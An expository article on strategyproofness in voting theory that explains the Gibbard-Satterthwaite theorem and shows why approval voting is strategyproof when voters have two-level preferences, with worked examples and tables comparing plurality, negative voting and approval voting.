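# Strategyproof voting rules with approval ballots: what changes when voters report a set of alternatives

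## What it means for a voting rule to be strategyproof

A voting rule is a procedure that takes a ballot from each voter and returns an outcome. It is strategyproof if no voter can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. When voters rank three or more alternatives, almost no reasonable rule is strategyproof. Many rules are strategyproof when voters instead report the set of alternatives they accept, if their preferences only divide the alternatives into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

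### Preferences, ballots and rules

The alternatives are the options that can win, such as candidates for an office, projects that could be funded, or starting times for a meeting. Each voter has a preference over them. A preference is strict if the voter is never indifferent between two alternatives, as when she prefers c to b and b to a. It has ties if the voter considers some alternatives equally good, as when she likes b and c equally and prefers both to a.

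The ballot is what the voter hands in, and it is separate from the voter's honest preference. Depending on the election, it may be a single name, a ranking or a set of names, and the rule uses only the ballots. We can speak of manipulation only if we also know the honest preference, as Vlek (2009) points out in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides on a 1973 paper by the philosopher of that name.

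When ballots are sets, the same ballot can stand for quite different preferences. *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (Lederer, 2025) considers voters who report a range of neighbouring alternatives on a line, such as starting times for a group dinner. A voter who reports 18:30 to 19:30 may find all those times equally good and like other times less the further they are from that range. Another may accept those times and find all others equally bad. A third may have a single favourite time and report every time they consider good enough. Whether a different ballot would have served the voter better depends on which of these is true. Lederer's test of strategyproofness therefore takes the reported range to be the voter's set of favourites.

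Let f be the rule, B a voter's honest ballot, B′ any other ballot that voter could cast, and R the ballots of everyone else. The rule is strategyproof if the voter finds f(B, R) at least as good as f(B′, R) for every voter, every preference the voter might have, every B′ and every R. An honest ballot may do no better than another ballot, but it can never do worse, even when the other voters cast a combination of ballots that nobody expects. A single counterexample is therefore enough to show that a rule is not strategyproof.

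Under plurality, each voter casts a single-choice ballot, which names exactly one alternative, and the alternative with the most votes wins. This rule is not strategyproof, as a three-voter example from *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, shows. Ties go to the alternative that comes first in the alphabet. Voter 1 votes for a, voter 2 votes for b, and voter 3 prefers c to b and b to a. If voter 3 votes for c, the three alternatives tie and a wins. If voter 3 votes for b instead, b wins, which voter 3 prefers to a.

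| Voter 3 votes for | Votes for a | Votes for b | Votes for c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, the favourite | 1 | 1 | 1 | a, on the tie-break |
| b, the second choice | 1 | 2 | 0 | b |

The honest vote elects the alternative that voter 3 likes least. By deserting c, voter 3 gets b.

Conitzer and Walsh give several reasons to worry about manipulation, a technical term that carries no blame. An alternative that most people like can lose merely because everyone expects it to lose, and since its supporters voted for something else, nobody finds out afterwards how popular it was. Well-informed voters cast more effective ballots than badly informed ones. Voters also put effort into working out how to vote that they could have put into something useful. Some theorists, however, hold that democrats need not worry about manipulation.

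A designer usually wants other properties besides strategyproofness. These six recur most often.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | If all voters report the same outcome and nothing else, that outcome wins. | Under plurality, if every voter names b, then b wins. |
| Onto | Every alternative wins under some combination of ballots. | A rule that elects a whatever the ballots are is not onto. |
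| Dictatorial | One fixed voter always gets a most preferred outcome. | "Elect whatever voter 1 ranks first." |
| Anonymous | The outcome does not depend on which voter cast which ballot. | Plurality is anonymous; a rule that counts the chair's ballot twice is not. |
| Neutral | The rule treats all alternatives alike. | Plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking is not neutral, because ties favour a. |
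| Pareto-efficient | No other outcome is at least as good for every voter and better for some voter. | If every voter prefers b to a, then a does not win. |

Anonymity and neutrality can conflict even when no one votes strategically. Suppose voter 1 names a, voter 2 names b, and the rule must return one winner, say a. If the two voters exchange ballots, a must still win by anonymity. But the exchange has the same effect as swapping the names of the two alternatives, so b must win by neutrality. A rule that always returns a single winner must violate one of the two properties here, and most authors give up neutrality by fixing a tie-breaking order. Ceron and Gonzalez, in *Approval voting without ballot restrictions*, keep both properties by letting the rule return all the tied alternatives.

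### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Strategyproofness alone is easy to satisfy. A rule that ignores the ballots and always elects a is strategyproof, since no misreport changes the result. So is a dictatorship, and so is a majority vote between a and b under which c can never win. The theorem that Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s rules out nearly all other rules. Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues (2024) state in *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* that when voters rank at least three alternatives and one is elected, any rule that is both strategyproof and onto is dictatorial.

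The theorem assumes that each voter may have any strict ranking. The set of preferences voters may have is called the domain, so here the domain is unrestricted. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) states the result as an equivalence, since a dictatorship is also strategyproof and onto.

Many statements of the theorem use "unanimous" where this one uses "onto". The two conditions are equivalent for strategyproof rules, as *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) recalls. A unanimous rule is always onto. Conversely, if a strategyproof rule is onto, b wins under some set of rankings. Let the voters switch, one at a time, to rankings with b on top. If a switch made b lose, that voter, who now ranks b first, would gain by reporting the old ranking, which contradicts strategyproofness. So b still wins when every voter ranks it first.

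With two alternatives, majority rule is strategyproof because a vote for one's favourite can only help it. Three alternatives are enough to change this because voters then have a middle option, as the case of two voters shows. Suppose a rule is strategyproof and onto, and hold voter 1's ranking fixed. Voter 2's menu is the set of alternatives that voter 2 can make win by changing their own ranking. The rule must choose the alternative on the menu that voter 2 likes best, since otherwise voter 2 would misreport to get it. Voter 1's favourite is always on the menu, since it wins if voter 2 also ranks it first.

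The menu depends only on voter 1's first choice. Suppose two rankings that both begin with x led to different menus, one with z and one without. If voter 2 ranked z first and x second, the outcome would be z under one ranking and x under the other, so voter 1 could gain by switching to the ranking that yields x.

Suppose the menu contains y and voter 1's favourite, x, but not z. Let voter 1 rank x first, z second and y third, and let voter 2 rank z first and y second. Voter 2 takes y because z isn't on the menu. If voter 1 had falsely ranked z first, z would have won as both voters' first choice, and voter 1 prefers z to y. A strategyproof rule can't allow this, so the menu must contain either only voter 1's favourite or every alternative.

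Whether voter 2 has a choice also can't depend on which alternative voter 1 ranks first. Suppose voter 2 has no choice when voter 1 ranks x first, but a free choice when voter 1 ranks y first. A voter 1 who likes y best, x next and z least would then claim to like x best whenever voter 2 was about to pick z. So either voter 2 never has a choice and voter 1 is the dictator, or voter 2 always has a free choice and is the dictator. Induction extends the result to any number of voters.

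The last two steps both use a third alternative. With only x and y, the rule "elect x unless both voters ask for y" is strategyproof and has no dictator. Under this rule, voter 2 decides the outcome only when voter 1 asks for y.

Allowing voters to report ties does not remove the problem. Moreno and Walker describe the theorem for schemes in which participants may report any preference, including ties. If the number of alternatives is finite and more than two of them can win, such a scheme is manipulable or dictatorial. They add that the theorem leaves open the case in which the alternatives have some natural structure, such as an order, that limits which preferences are reasonable.

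### Gibbard's theorem for any kind of ballot

*Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) shows that replacing rankings with scores, sets or points to distribute does not avoid the impossibility result for ranked ballots. Its theorem applies to game forms, which are procedures without chance in which each participant picks an action from a list and the actions together determine the outcome. Ranking three candidates, ticking boxes and giving marks out of ten are all such actions.

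A game form doesn't specify which action is honest, so Gibbard needed a substitute for strategyproofness. An action is dominant for a voter if it serves that voter's preference at least as well as any other action would, whatever the other voters do. In Vlek's definitions, a game form is straightforward if every voter has a dominant action for every possible preference, and a dictator is a voter who can force any possible outcome by choosing a suitable action. Every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

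If each preference has a dominant action, a game form can be turned into a voting rule by adding a clerk who asks voters for their preference rankings and carries out the matching actions for them. No voter could gain by lying to the clerk. Gibbard's proof derives a ranking for the whole group from this voting rule and applies Kenneth Arrow's earlier impossibility theorem about group rankings to it. The theorem about voting rules then follows as a special case.

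No ballot format is enough by itself to make a voting rule strategyproof. If voters may have any preference over three or more possible winners, and no voter is a dictator, then some voter's best ballot will sometimes depend on how the others vote.

### Approval ballots and dichotomous preferences

An approval ballot names a set of alternatives of any size. Approval voting elects the alternative named on the most ballots, with ties broken here by a fixed order. In the framework of Ceron and Gonzalez, plurality and approval voting both elect the alternative with the most endorsements and differ only in whether a voter may endorse one alternative or any number. A ballot that names every alternative does not affect who wins, because it adds one to every count.

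Gibbard's theorem also covers approval voting, which the voter from the plurality example can illustrate. Voter 3 still prefers c to b and b to a, and ties are still broken alphabetically. If the other two ballots are {a} and {b}, voter 3 should include b, because {b, c} elects b, while {c} leaves a three-way tie that a wins. If the other ballots are {b} and {c}, voter 3 should leave b out, because {c} elects c, while {b, c} ties b with c and b wins. No ballot is best in both situations. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) also notes that approval voting is no longer strategyproof once voters have underlying preferences with more than two levels.

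Voter 3 has trouble deciding whether to approve b, the middle alternative. A voter with dichotomous preferences has no middle alternative, because they like some alternatives equally and dislike the rest equally. *The Obnoxious Facility Location Game with Dichotomous Preferences* (2021), a study of where to put a facility that people may not want near them, uses the terms top tier and bottom tier for these two groups. The voter's honest approval ballot is the top tier, and the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Peter Fishburn proved that under approval voting no other ballot ever gives such a voter a better result.

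This does not contradict either theorem, because the domain of preferences is smaller. With three alternatives, there are thirteen possible preferences if ties are allowed. Six are strict rankings, and the other seven are dichotomous, counting complete indifference as one. The two-voter argument above relied on voters who rank one alternative first, another second and a third last, and no such voter exists on the dichotomous domain. Caragiannis and colleagues note that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to approval preferences, and that its known extensions to rankings with ties do not apply either.

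### Unanimity when ballots are sets

With single-choice ballots, voters agree when they all name the same alternative, but with sets they can agree to different degrees. For example, if three voters report {a, b}, {b, c} and {b}, they all approve b even though no two ballots are the same.

Lederer distinguishes unanimity from strong unanimity. Unanimity requires x to win when every voter reports only x. Strong unanimity applies whenever at least one alternative is on every ballot, and it requires one of those shared alternatives to win. In the example, strong unanimity requires b, while unanimity leaves the outcome open. Caragiannis and colleagues use the narrow version for committees of a fixed size k, so if all voters approve the same k alternatives and no others, those k form the committee.

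Approval voting satisfies the strong version, since an alternative on every ballot has the highest possible count and can tie only with others on every ballot. But a rule can be strategyproof on the dichotomous domain and satisfy only the narrow version. One such rule elects whichever alternative comes first alphabetically among those named on any ballot. It is anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof, because a voter who dislikes the winner cannot remove it from other people's ballots, and naming further alternatives can only move the result to an earlier letter that the voter also dislikes. In the example, though, it elects a, which one voter likes, even though all three like b.

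The one-voter-at-a-time argument that turned "onto" into "unanimous" shows why a strategyproof rule can satisfy plain unanimity but not strong unanimity. If b is winning and a voter switches to the ballot {b}, strategyproofness requires that b still win. If the voter switches to {a, b} instead, a may win, since that voter likes both equally, but the other voters may dislike a. On the dichotomous domain, Pareto-efficiency implies strong unanimity, because when all voters approve of some alternative, an efficient rule must elect one they all approve of. A designer who wants this guarantee should therefore require strong unanimity or Pareto-efficiency explicitly, since plain unanimity and strategyproofness together guarantee neither.

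## Matching the ballot to the voters' preferences

Approval voting under dichotomous preferences differs from the elections that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers because voters submit a set instead of a ranking and their preferences have only two levels. The simpler preferences make strategyproof rules possible, but the ballot must also let voters report those preferences in full, which a single-choice ballot does not.

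### One name or several, two levels or more

We can separate the two changes by keeping the rule fixed and varying the ballot and the preferences independently. Suppose there are at least three alternatives, the one with the most votes wins, and ties go to the alphabetically first alternative.

| Preferences | Ballot | What an honest voter reports | Is this always optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Single-choice | The favourite | No |
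| Strict | Approval | The favourite alone, the top two, the top three and so on | No, for any of these ballots |
| Dichotomous | Single-choice | Any one liked alternative | Only for voters who like exactly one |
| Dichotomous | Approval | All liked alternatives | Yes |

With strict preferences and single-choice ballots, the honest vote is clear because every voter has exactly one favourite. Voters can still sometimes get a better result by voting dishonestly, as voter 3 did in the plurality example by voting for b instead of c.

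An approval ballot lets the voter support both b and c. But it also makes honesty ambiguous. The ballots {c} and {b, c} are both sincere, because on each the voter likes every approved alternative at least as much as every unapproved one. As the earlier example showed, neither ballot is best in every situation. An official instruction such as "approve your top two" would settle which ballot counts as honest, but following it would still be a mistake whenever b and c are the two front-runners.

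With dichotomous preferences and single-choice ballots, voters have difficulty choosing among alternatives they like equally. Suppose one voter likes a and b equally and dislikes c, and there are three other voters.

| The other three ballots | Voter names a | Voter names b | Voter approves a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, c | c wins | b wins | b wins |
| a, c, c | a wins | c wins | a wins |

Naming a or naming b would be honest, but neither is the best vote in both situations. The voter has no reason to lie but must still guess which of the two liked alternatives has more support among the other voters. The approval ballot {a, b} makes this guess unnecessary because it helps whichever of the two is in contention.

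Under plurality, a voter who likes only one alternative can report everything they like by naming it, so they don't have to choose which liked alternative to name. If every voter liked only one alternative, plurality would be strategyproof.

### Why the honest approval ballot is always optimal

Under approval voting, a voter with dichotomous preferences can misreport only by adding alternatives they dislike or dropping ones they like. Every false ballot can therefore be reached from the honest one by making these changes one at a time. A proof of strategyproofness only needs to show that no single change can turn a disliked winner into a liked one.

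An alternative x is ahead of y if x has more votes, or if they are tied and x comes earlier in the tie-breaking order. The winner is the alternative ahead of all the others.

1. *Adding a disliked alternative, d.* This gives d one more vote and changes no other count. Suppose that a liked alternative, x, wins after the step. Then x is ahead of every rival, including d with its extra vote. Without that vote d would only be weaker, so x was already winning before the step.

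2. *Dropping a liked alternative, y.* This takes one vote from y and changes no other count. Suppose again that a liked alternative, x, wins after the step. Before the step, x was already ahead of every alternative except possibly y. The winner was therefore x or y, and the voter likes both.

Suppose a false ballot elects an alternative the voter likes. If we undo the steps one at a time until the ballot is honest, the winner after each change is still one the voter likes, so the honest ballot also elects such an alternative. If the false ballot elects an alternative the voter dislikes, the honest ballot can't do worse. Approval voting is therefore strategyproof on the dichotomous domain.

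An honest ballot doesn't guarantee that the voter gets an alternative they like. If the other voters give five votes to *a* and four each to *b* and *c*, a voter who likes *b* and *c* and approves both creates a three-way tie, and *a* wins the tie-break. No other ballot would have helped, since neither *b* nor *c* can get more than five votes.

The argument needs two levels of preference for the case where the winner is x or y and the voter likes both. If the voter preferred x to y, dropping y from the ballot could change the winner from y to x, which would be a gain. The voter with three levels in the earlier approval example gained this way by leaving b off the ballot.

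The tie-breaking order must also be independent of the ballots. Suppose that a tie goes to the alternative on the shortest ballot, and that any remaining tie is broken alphabetically. Voter 1 likes a and b, and voter 2 reports {c}. If voter 1 honestly reports {a, b}, all three alternatives have one vote and c wins because its ballot is shorter. If voter 1 reports only {a}, then a and c tie on equally short ballots and a wins alphabetically, so voter 1 gets a better result by leaving out b. This rule is therefore not strategyproof, even though it differs from approval voting only when there is a tie.

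The rule stays strategyproof when voters have unequal weights, as long as the weights are fixed in advance. *The Obnoxious Facility Location Game with Dichotomous Preferences* proves this for a weighted version in which each voter adds a larger number of points to the alternatives they approve and a smaller number to the rest. Both numbers are public and may differ from voter to voter, as they might at a shareholders' meeting. The two steps work as before, because approving an alternative still raises only that alternative's total.

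### Dominance and admissible ballots

Many elections limit how many alternatives a voter may name on the ballot. Brams and Fishburn, in *Approval Voting* (1978), compared all the systems that differ only in this limit. In every system, voters may abstain and the alternative with the most votes wins. With m alternatives, each system is a list of permitted numbers between 1 and m − 1, so four alternatives give seven systems. Plurality permits only 1, a rule requiring exactly two names permits only 2, and approval voting permits every number from 1 to m − 1. The lists omit m because naming all the alternatives has the same effect as abstaining.

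Brams and Fishburn did not fix a tie-breaking order. They treated the set of tied alternatives as the outcome, so they had to assume something about how voters compare ties. They made two assumptions:

- A voter who prefers a to b prefers a win for a to a tie between them, and prefers the tie to a win for b.
- Suppose the groups A, B and C run from better to worse, so that the voter never prefers a member of a later group to a member of an earlier one. Then a tie among the members of A and B is at least as good as a tie among the members of B and C.

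Both assumptions are reasonable if a lottery settles ties, but less so if a tie leads to another round of voting. Brams and Fishburn describe a voter who prefers a to b, b to c, and c to d, and who expects c to win a runoff among a, b and c, but b to win one among b, c and d. This voter would rather have the second runoff, although it replaces a, their favourite, with d, their least favourite. The alphabetical tie-breaking used here also conflicts with Brams and Fishburn's first assumption, because a tie between a and b becomes a win for a. Alphabetical tie-breaking therefore needs its own proof, such as the step-by-step one above.

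One ballot dominates another if it leads to an outcome at least as good whatever the other voters do, and to a better one in at least one situation. Brams and Fishburn show that the voter's preference alone determines which ballots dominate which. Ballot S dominates ballot T if the names found only on S come from the top of the preference and the names found only on T come from the bottom. A group of names comes from the top if no name outside it is better than one inside it, and from the bottom if no name outside it is worse than one inside it. The one exception is that an empty ballot and a full ballot have the same effect, so neither dominates the other.

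Take a voter who prefers a to b and b to c:

- {a} dominates {a, c}, because the ballots differ only in c, the worst alternative.
- {a, b} dominates {b}, because they differ only in a, the best.
- Neither of {a} and {a, b} dominates the other. They differ only in b, which is neither at the top nor at the bottom.

With dichotomous preferences, all the alternatives a voter likes are tied for best and all the others are tied for worst. The honest approval ballot lists exactly the liked alternatives, so any other ballot must omit a liked alternative, include a disliked one, or both. The honest ballot therefore dominates every other ballot.

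A ballot is admissible if the system permits it and no other permitted ballot dominates it. Under approval voting, the admissible ballots are those that include all of the voter's most preferred alternatives and none of the least preferred. Alternatives in between are optional. Under plurality, a vote for anything except a least preferred alternative is admissible. A vote for b alone can be admissible under plurality because the system doesn't permit {a, b}, the ballot that dominates it.

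Brams and Fishburn counted the admissible ballots for four alternatives. In their notation, a(bc)d stands for a voter who likes a best, b and c equally in the middle, and d least. They included negative voting, in which each voter casts one vote either for or against an alternative. A vote against d has the same effect as a vote for a, b and c, so negative voting is the system that lets voters name either one or three alternatives.

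| Preference | Levels | Approval voting | Negative voting | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a(bcd) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (abc)d | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (ab)(cd) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| (ab)cd | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| ab(cd) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| a(bc)d | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| abcd | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Under approval voting, a voter with any of the three kinds of two-level preference has only one ballot worth considering. Under plurality, this is true only for a voter who likes exactly one alternative. Under negative voting, it is also true for a voter who dislikes exactly one, but a voter who likes two and dislikes two has as many as four ballots worth considering.

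With three or four levels of preference, approval voting has no general advantage in this count. A voter with the preference a(bc)d has four admissible ballots under approval voting, three under plurality and two under negative voting. With the preference abcd, one of the four approval ballots, {a, c}, isn't sincere because it skips b. The count is still an answer to the objection that approval voting gives people too many choices. Four alternatives allow fifteen approval ballots that differ in effect, but a voter who has any preference among the alternatives never needs to consider more than four of these ballots.

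The plurality column shows that one name is enough only under narrow conditions. Brams and Fishburn cite a poll by Kellett and Mott in which 225 Pennsylvania voters saw sample ballots for the 1976 presidential primaries, with eight candidates in each party. When asked to vote for any candidates they could support, 72 percent of those voting chose two, three or four. This suggests that few voters find only one alternative acceptable when there are many to choose from, though it doesn't show that they liked all of their choices equally.

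### Why any limit on the number of names causes trouble

Brams and Fishburn call a system strategyproof for a given preference if it leaves exactly one admissible ballot. A voter with that preference never has to think about what others will do. They prove that approval voting is strategyproof for every dichotomous preference, and that no other system in their comparison is. None of the systems is strategyproof for preferences with three or more levels.

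Any other system lets voters name some number of alternatives but not a neighbouring number, which causes the problem. Suppose voters may name two alternatives but not three. A voter who likes three has to leave one out, and the best one to leave out depends on which of them has a chance of winning. Now suppose voters must name exactly two. A voter who likes only one has to add an alternative they dislike. The safest addition is one that can't win, and which alternatives can't win depends on the other ballots.

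Such forced additions can lead voters to name the alternative they like least. Brams and Fishburn consider five alternatives, a system that lets voters name either one or three, and a voter who likes a best, then b and c equally, then d, then e. The ballot {a, b, e} is admissible for this voter. If the voter wants to support a and b, they must add a third name, and adding c could cause a to lose. If e has no chance of winning, adding e does no harm.

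A designer who expects dichotomous preferences has a reason to remove instructions such as "vote for up to three" from single-winner ballots. Such a limit brings back strategic voting for everyone who likes more than three alternatives.

The theorem covers only systems in which the alternative with the most votes wins. Other rules can be strategyproof with single-choice ballots, such as the earlier rule that elects the alphabetically first alternative named on any ballot. Under that rule, a voter with dichotomous preferences can name the alphabetically first alternative they like. The rule favours alternatives early in the alphabet, so it is not neutral. Vorsatz shows in *Approval Voting on Dichotomous Preferences* that approval voting is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, including neutrality, anonymity and strategyproofness.

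### How plurality can miss the majority's choice

A ballot that lets voters express too little can also produce a bad outcome when everyone votes honestly. Brams and Fishburn give an example with 2N + 1 voters and three alternatives, a, b and c. One voter likes only a, N like only b, and N like both a and c. With N = 10, the 21 voters could vote as follows.

| Voters | Like | Approval ballot | Possible single-choice ballots |
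|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | {a} | 1 for a |
| 10 | b | {b} | 10 for b |
| 10 | a and c | {a, c} | 8 for a, 2 for c |
| **Result** | | a 11, b 10, c 10 | a 9, b 10, c 2 |

Eleven voters prefer a to b and ten prefer b to a. One voter prefers a to c and nobody prefers c to a. So a wins every head-to-head comparison, and approval voting elects it. Under plurality, two votes for c are enough to let b win, although eleven of the 21 voters dislike b. Those two voters are voting honestly, because they like c as much as a and the ballot lets them name only one.

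A Condorcet winner is an alternative that loses no head-to-head majority vote. With honest approval ballots and dichotomous preferences, approval voting always elects one. Voters who approve both x and y, or neither, are indifferent between them, and the remaining voters approve only the one they prefer. So x has more approvals than y exactly when more voters prefer x to y. Brams and Fishburn prove that every other system in their comparison sometimes elects an alternative that is not a Condorcet winner, even when all voters have dichotomous preferences and use admissible ballots.

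They see the same pattern in the 1970 election for a United States Senate seat in New York. The conservative James Buckley won with 39 percent, while the more liberal Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell received 37 and 24 percent. A majority almost certainly preferred either liberal to Buckley. William Stratmann estimated that under approval voting Goodell would have won with about 59 percent, and Buckley and Ottinger would have received about 55 percent each. He had to guess whom each candidate's supporters would also have approved. Many New Yorkers presumably liked one liberal better than the other, so the theorem about dichotomous preferences doesn't strictly apply to them.

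### The revelation principle

The alphabetical rule shows that a single-choice ballot can sometimes be enough. A less expressive ballot gives voters fewer ways to lie, but it cannot make a rule truthful that is not truthful with approval ballots, as long as the domain of possible preferences stays the same. This follows from the revelation principle, which Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) prove in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*.

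Take any procedure, with any kind of ballot, in which every possible preference has a dominant ballot. If a preference has several, pick one. Now bring back the clerk from Gibbard's theorem, who turns each reported preference into the matching ballot. In symbols, if g is the original procedure and s(P) is the dominant ballot for preference P, the new rule is

h(P₁, …, Pₙ) = g(s(P₁), …, s(Pₙ)).

A voter who lies to the clerk only makes the clerk cast a different ballot. The voter could have cast that ballot under the original procedure, where it would not have led to a better result. So honesty is optimal under the new rule, and honest voters get the same outcome as before.

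On the dichotomous domain, a voter's full preference is the set of alternatives they like, so voters can report it to the clerk on an approval ballot. Under the alphabetical rule, the clerk receives {b, c} and names b. Any rule that works with single-choice ballots on this domain therefore also works with approval ballots.

The converse is false, because single-choice ballots can't reproduce approval voting. With three alternatives, voters can cast seven approval ballots that differ in effect, but only four single-choice ballots, counting abstention. If voters with seven different preferences share four ballots, some with different preferences must cast the same one, and no rule can then treat those voters differently. A rule that reproduced approval voting would have to, because any two of the seven approval ballots lead to different winners for some combination of other votes.

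The same reasoning explains why approval ballots don't help voters with strict preferences. Their full preference is a ranking, and an approval ballot conveys only part of it. Suppose a rule for approval ballots, with three possible winners and no dictator, gave every strict ranking a dominant ballot. Replacing each voter's ranking with its dominant ballot would then produce a strategyproof rule for rankings that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem proves impossible.

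The revelation principle guarantees only that honesty is one of the optimal reports. Dasgupta and colleagues construct an example with two participants in which some false reports are also optimal under the clerk's version of a procedure. If both participants use them, the outcome is not Pareto-efficient. The problem disappears when preferences are strict. Even when participants are indifferent between some outcomes, the three authors think it reasonable to expect people to tell the truth when a lie gains them nothing.

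The caveat matters here because dichotomous preferences consist mostly of ties. Under the alphabetical rule with approval ballots, suppose voter 1 likes b and c, and voter 2 likes only c. If both are honest, b wins. Voter 1 could leave out b without ever being worse off, and then c would win. Whether voter 2 gets a good result depends on which of two equally good ballots voter 1 chooses. Approval voting doesn't have this weakness in an electorate of reasonable size, because every false ballot does worse than the honest one in some situation. This is a reason for a designer to prefer approval voting to a rule under which honesty never hurts a voter but some false ballots never do worse.

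### Why more possible preferences make truthfulness harder

A ballot should let voters say as much as possible if the aim is to let them report preferences they already have. This does not necessarily hold if the ballot has to become richer because voters may have more kinds of preference.

Strategyproofness imposes one condition for each combination of a voter's preference, a false report and the other voters' reports. Each additional possible preference increases the number of possibilities for all three. The table shows the number of conditions for one voter when there are three alternatives and one other voter.

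| Preferences each voter may have | Number of preferences | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One liked alternative, the other two disliked | 3 | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 |
| At most two levels | 7 | 7 × 6 × 7 = 294 |
| Any preference, with or without ties | 13 | 13 × 12 × 13 = 2,028 |

Many of these conditions are easy to meet. For instance, a voter who is indifferent among all alternatives never gains from lying. But a larger domain adds conditions, and a rule that meets all the conditions on a small domain may violate one of the new ones.

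Plurality, for example, is strategyproof if every voter likes exactly one alternative. If voters can like two, the rule must also specify how to count a ballot such as {a, b}. Suppose it counts only the name that comes first in the alphabet. If the other ballots are {b}, {c} and {c}, the honest report {a, b} counts as a vote for a, and c wins. By reporting only {b}, the voter creates a tie that b wins. Plurality extended in this way is no longer strategyproof. Counting both names keeps it strategyproof and gives approval voting.

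No such repair is possible when voters may have any preference over the alternatives. Suppose a rule agrees with approval voting whenever everyone's preference is dichotomous, but does something else when some voters have three levels. With three or more voters, the rule has at least three possible winners and no dictator, because approval voting already does when preferences are dichotomous. By the version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem that allows ties, some voter can gain by misreporting. Keeping the approval ballot doesn't avoid this result, because strategyproofness depends on the preferences that voters have, including those they can't express on the ballot.

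## Checking whether voters have only two levels of preference

An honest approval ballot is guaranteed to be optimal only for a voter with two levels of preference. A designer can't tell from the ballots whether voters meet this condition, because every approval ballot is compatible with it. A voter who reports {a, b} may like both equally or may much prefer a. To check the condition, a designer needs to know how voters with more than two levels behave under approval voting and what evidence would reveal them.

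### A voter with a middle choice

Suppose a voter prefers a to b and b to c, and a lottery with equal chances breaks ties. The blog post *Is Approval Voting Strategyproof?* compares two situations that differ only in how the other voters vote.

| | Other votes for a | Other votes for b | Other votes for c | If the voter approves only a | If the voter approves a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 100 | 100 | 10 | a wins | a and b tie |
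| Situation 2 | 10 | 100 | 100 | b and c tie | b wins |

The voter does best by approving one name in situation 1 and two names in situation 2. Both ballots are sincere, so the voter never has to lie, but they do have to guess which two alternatives will be in front.

How much the guess matters depends on how good b is. Let a be worth 10 to the voter, b worth 6 and c worth 0. In situation 1, leaving out b raises the expected value of the result from 8 to 10. In situation 2, approving b raises it from 3 to 6. A voter who gives situation 1 probability p and situation 2 probability 1 − p should leave out b if 2p is greater than 3(1 − p), which means if p is above 0.6. In general, with u for the value of an alternative, the voter should leave out b when

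p > (u(b) − u(c)) / (u(a) − u(c)).

The right-hand side is b's place on a scale from 0 for the worst alternative to 1 for the best. With two levels of preference, b is at 0 or 1 and the forecast doesn't matter. If b is at 0.95, the voter gains by leaving it out only when they are more than 95 percent sure of situation 1. So under approval voting, voters whose preferences are close to two-level need to guess little, and those who place b near the middle need to guess most. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023), a simulation study of voting methods, uses a similar rule for strategic approval voters, who approve every candidate they value at least as highly as the result they expect.

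### Three levels and four levels

The voter with three levels chooses between sincere ballots. Brams and Fishburn proved that this is true of every such voter, and that it stops being true at four levels. They call a voting system sincere for a preference if every admissible ballot, meaning one that no other permitted ballot dominates, is sincere. Their theorem covers the same systems as before, which differ only in how many names a voter may write down:

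- With two levels, every system is sincere.
- With three levels, approval voting is always sincere, and it is the only system of which this is true.
- With four or more levels, no system is sincere.

This is because the middle levels are optional on an admissible approval ballot. With three levels, the optional alternatives are all equally good, so the voter can't approve a worse one while leaving out a better one. With four levels, the voter can do so by approving the lower middle level but not the upper. Among the seven kinds of preference over four alternatives in the earlier table, approval voting is sincere for six, negative voting for four and plurality for three.

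Brams and Fishburn give a case in which a voter does best by leaving such a gap. The voter prefers a to b, b to c, and c to d. The other voters each have two levels of preference. Some like a and b, and the rest like c and d, so a and b receive equally many votes from them, as do c and d. The voter expects one pair to lead the other by more than one vote but doesn't know which.

| Ballot | If a and b lead | If c and d lead |
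|---|---|---|
| {a} | a wins | c and d tie |
| {a, b} | a and b tie | c and d tie |
| {a, b, c} | a and b tie | c wins |
| {a, c} | a wins | c wins |

Only the ballot {a, c} elects the voter's preferred member of whichever pair leads. This ballot is insincere because it includes c but leaves out b, which the voter likes more. A voter who knew which pair was ahead could get the same result with a sincere ballot, {a} in the first case and {a, b, c} in the second. Skipping b helps only because the voter has to use the same ballot for both cases.

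### When the voter knows the other ballots

Endriss (2007), in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots*, asked whether a voter who knows all the other ballots could still need to cast a ballot with a gap. This test is weaker than strategyproofness because it allows voters to switch between sincere ballots. A rule fails only if some insincere ballot gives a voter a better result than every sincere one.

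With a fixed tie-breaking order, approval voting always passes this test, however many levels the voter has. If some ballot elects x, the voter can instead cast the sincere ballot that approves x and everything they like better than x. Then x gets at least as many votes as before, and every alternative worse than x gets at most as many as before. So x still beats all of them, and the winner is x or something better.

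The answer is less simple when the rule returns a set of tied alternatives and the voter doesn't know exactly how the tie will end. We then need to know how the voter compares such sets. Endriss assumes five conditions. The first two are that every set is at least as good as itself and that comparisons are transitive. The other three are:

- Take two sets of the same size. If we can pair their members so that each member of the second is at least as good as its partner in the first, the second set is at least as good.
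- Adding alternatives that are at least as good as every current member never makes a set worse.
- Removing alternatives that are no better than any of those that remain never makes a set worse.

These conditions leave many comparisons open, such as whether a voter who prefers a to b and b to c would rather have a tie among all three or a certain win for b.

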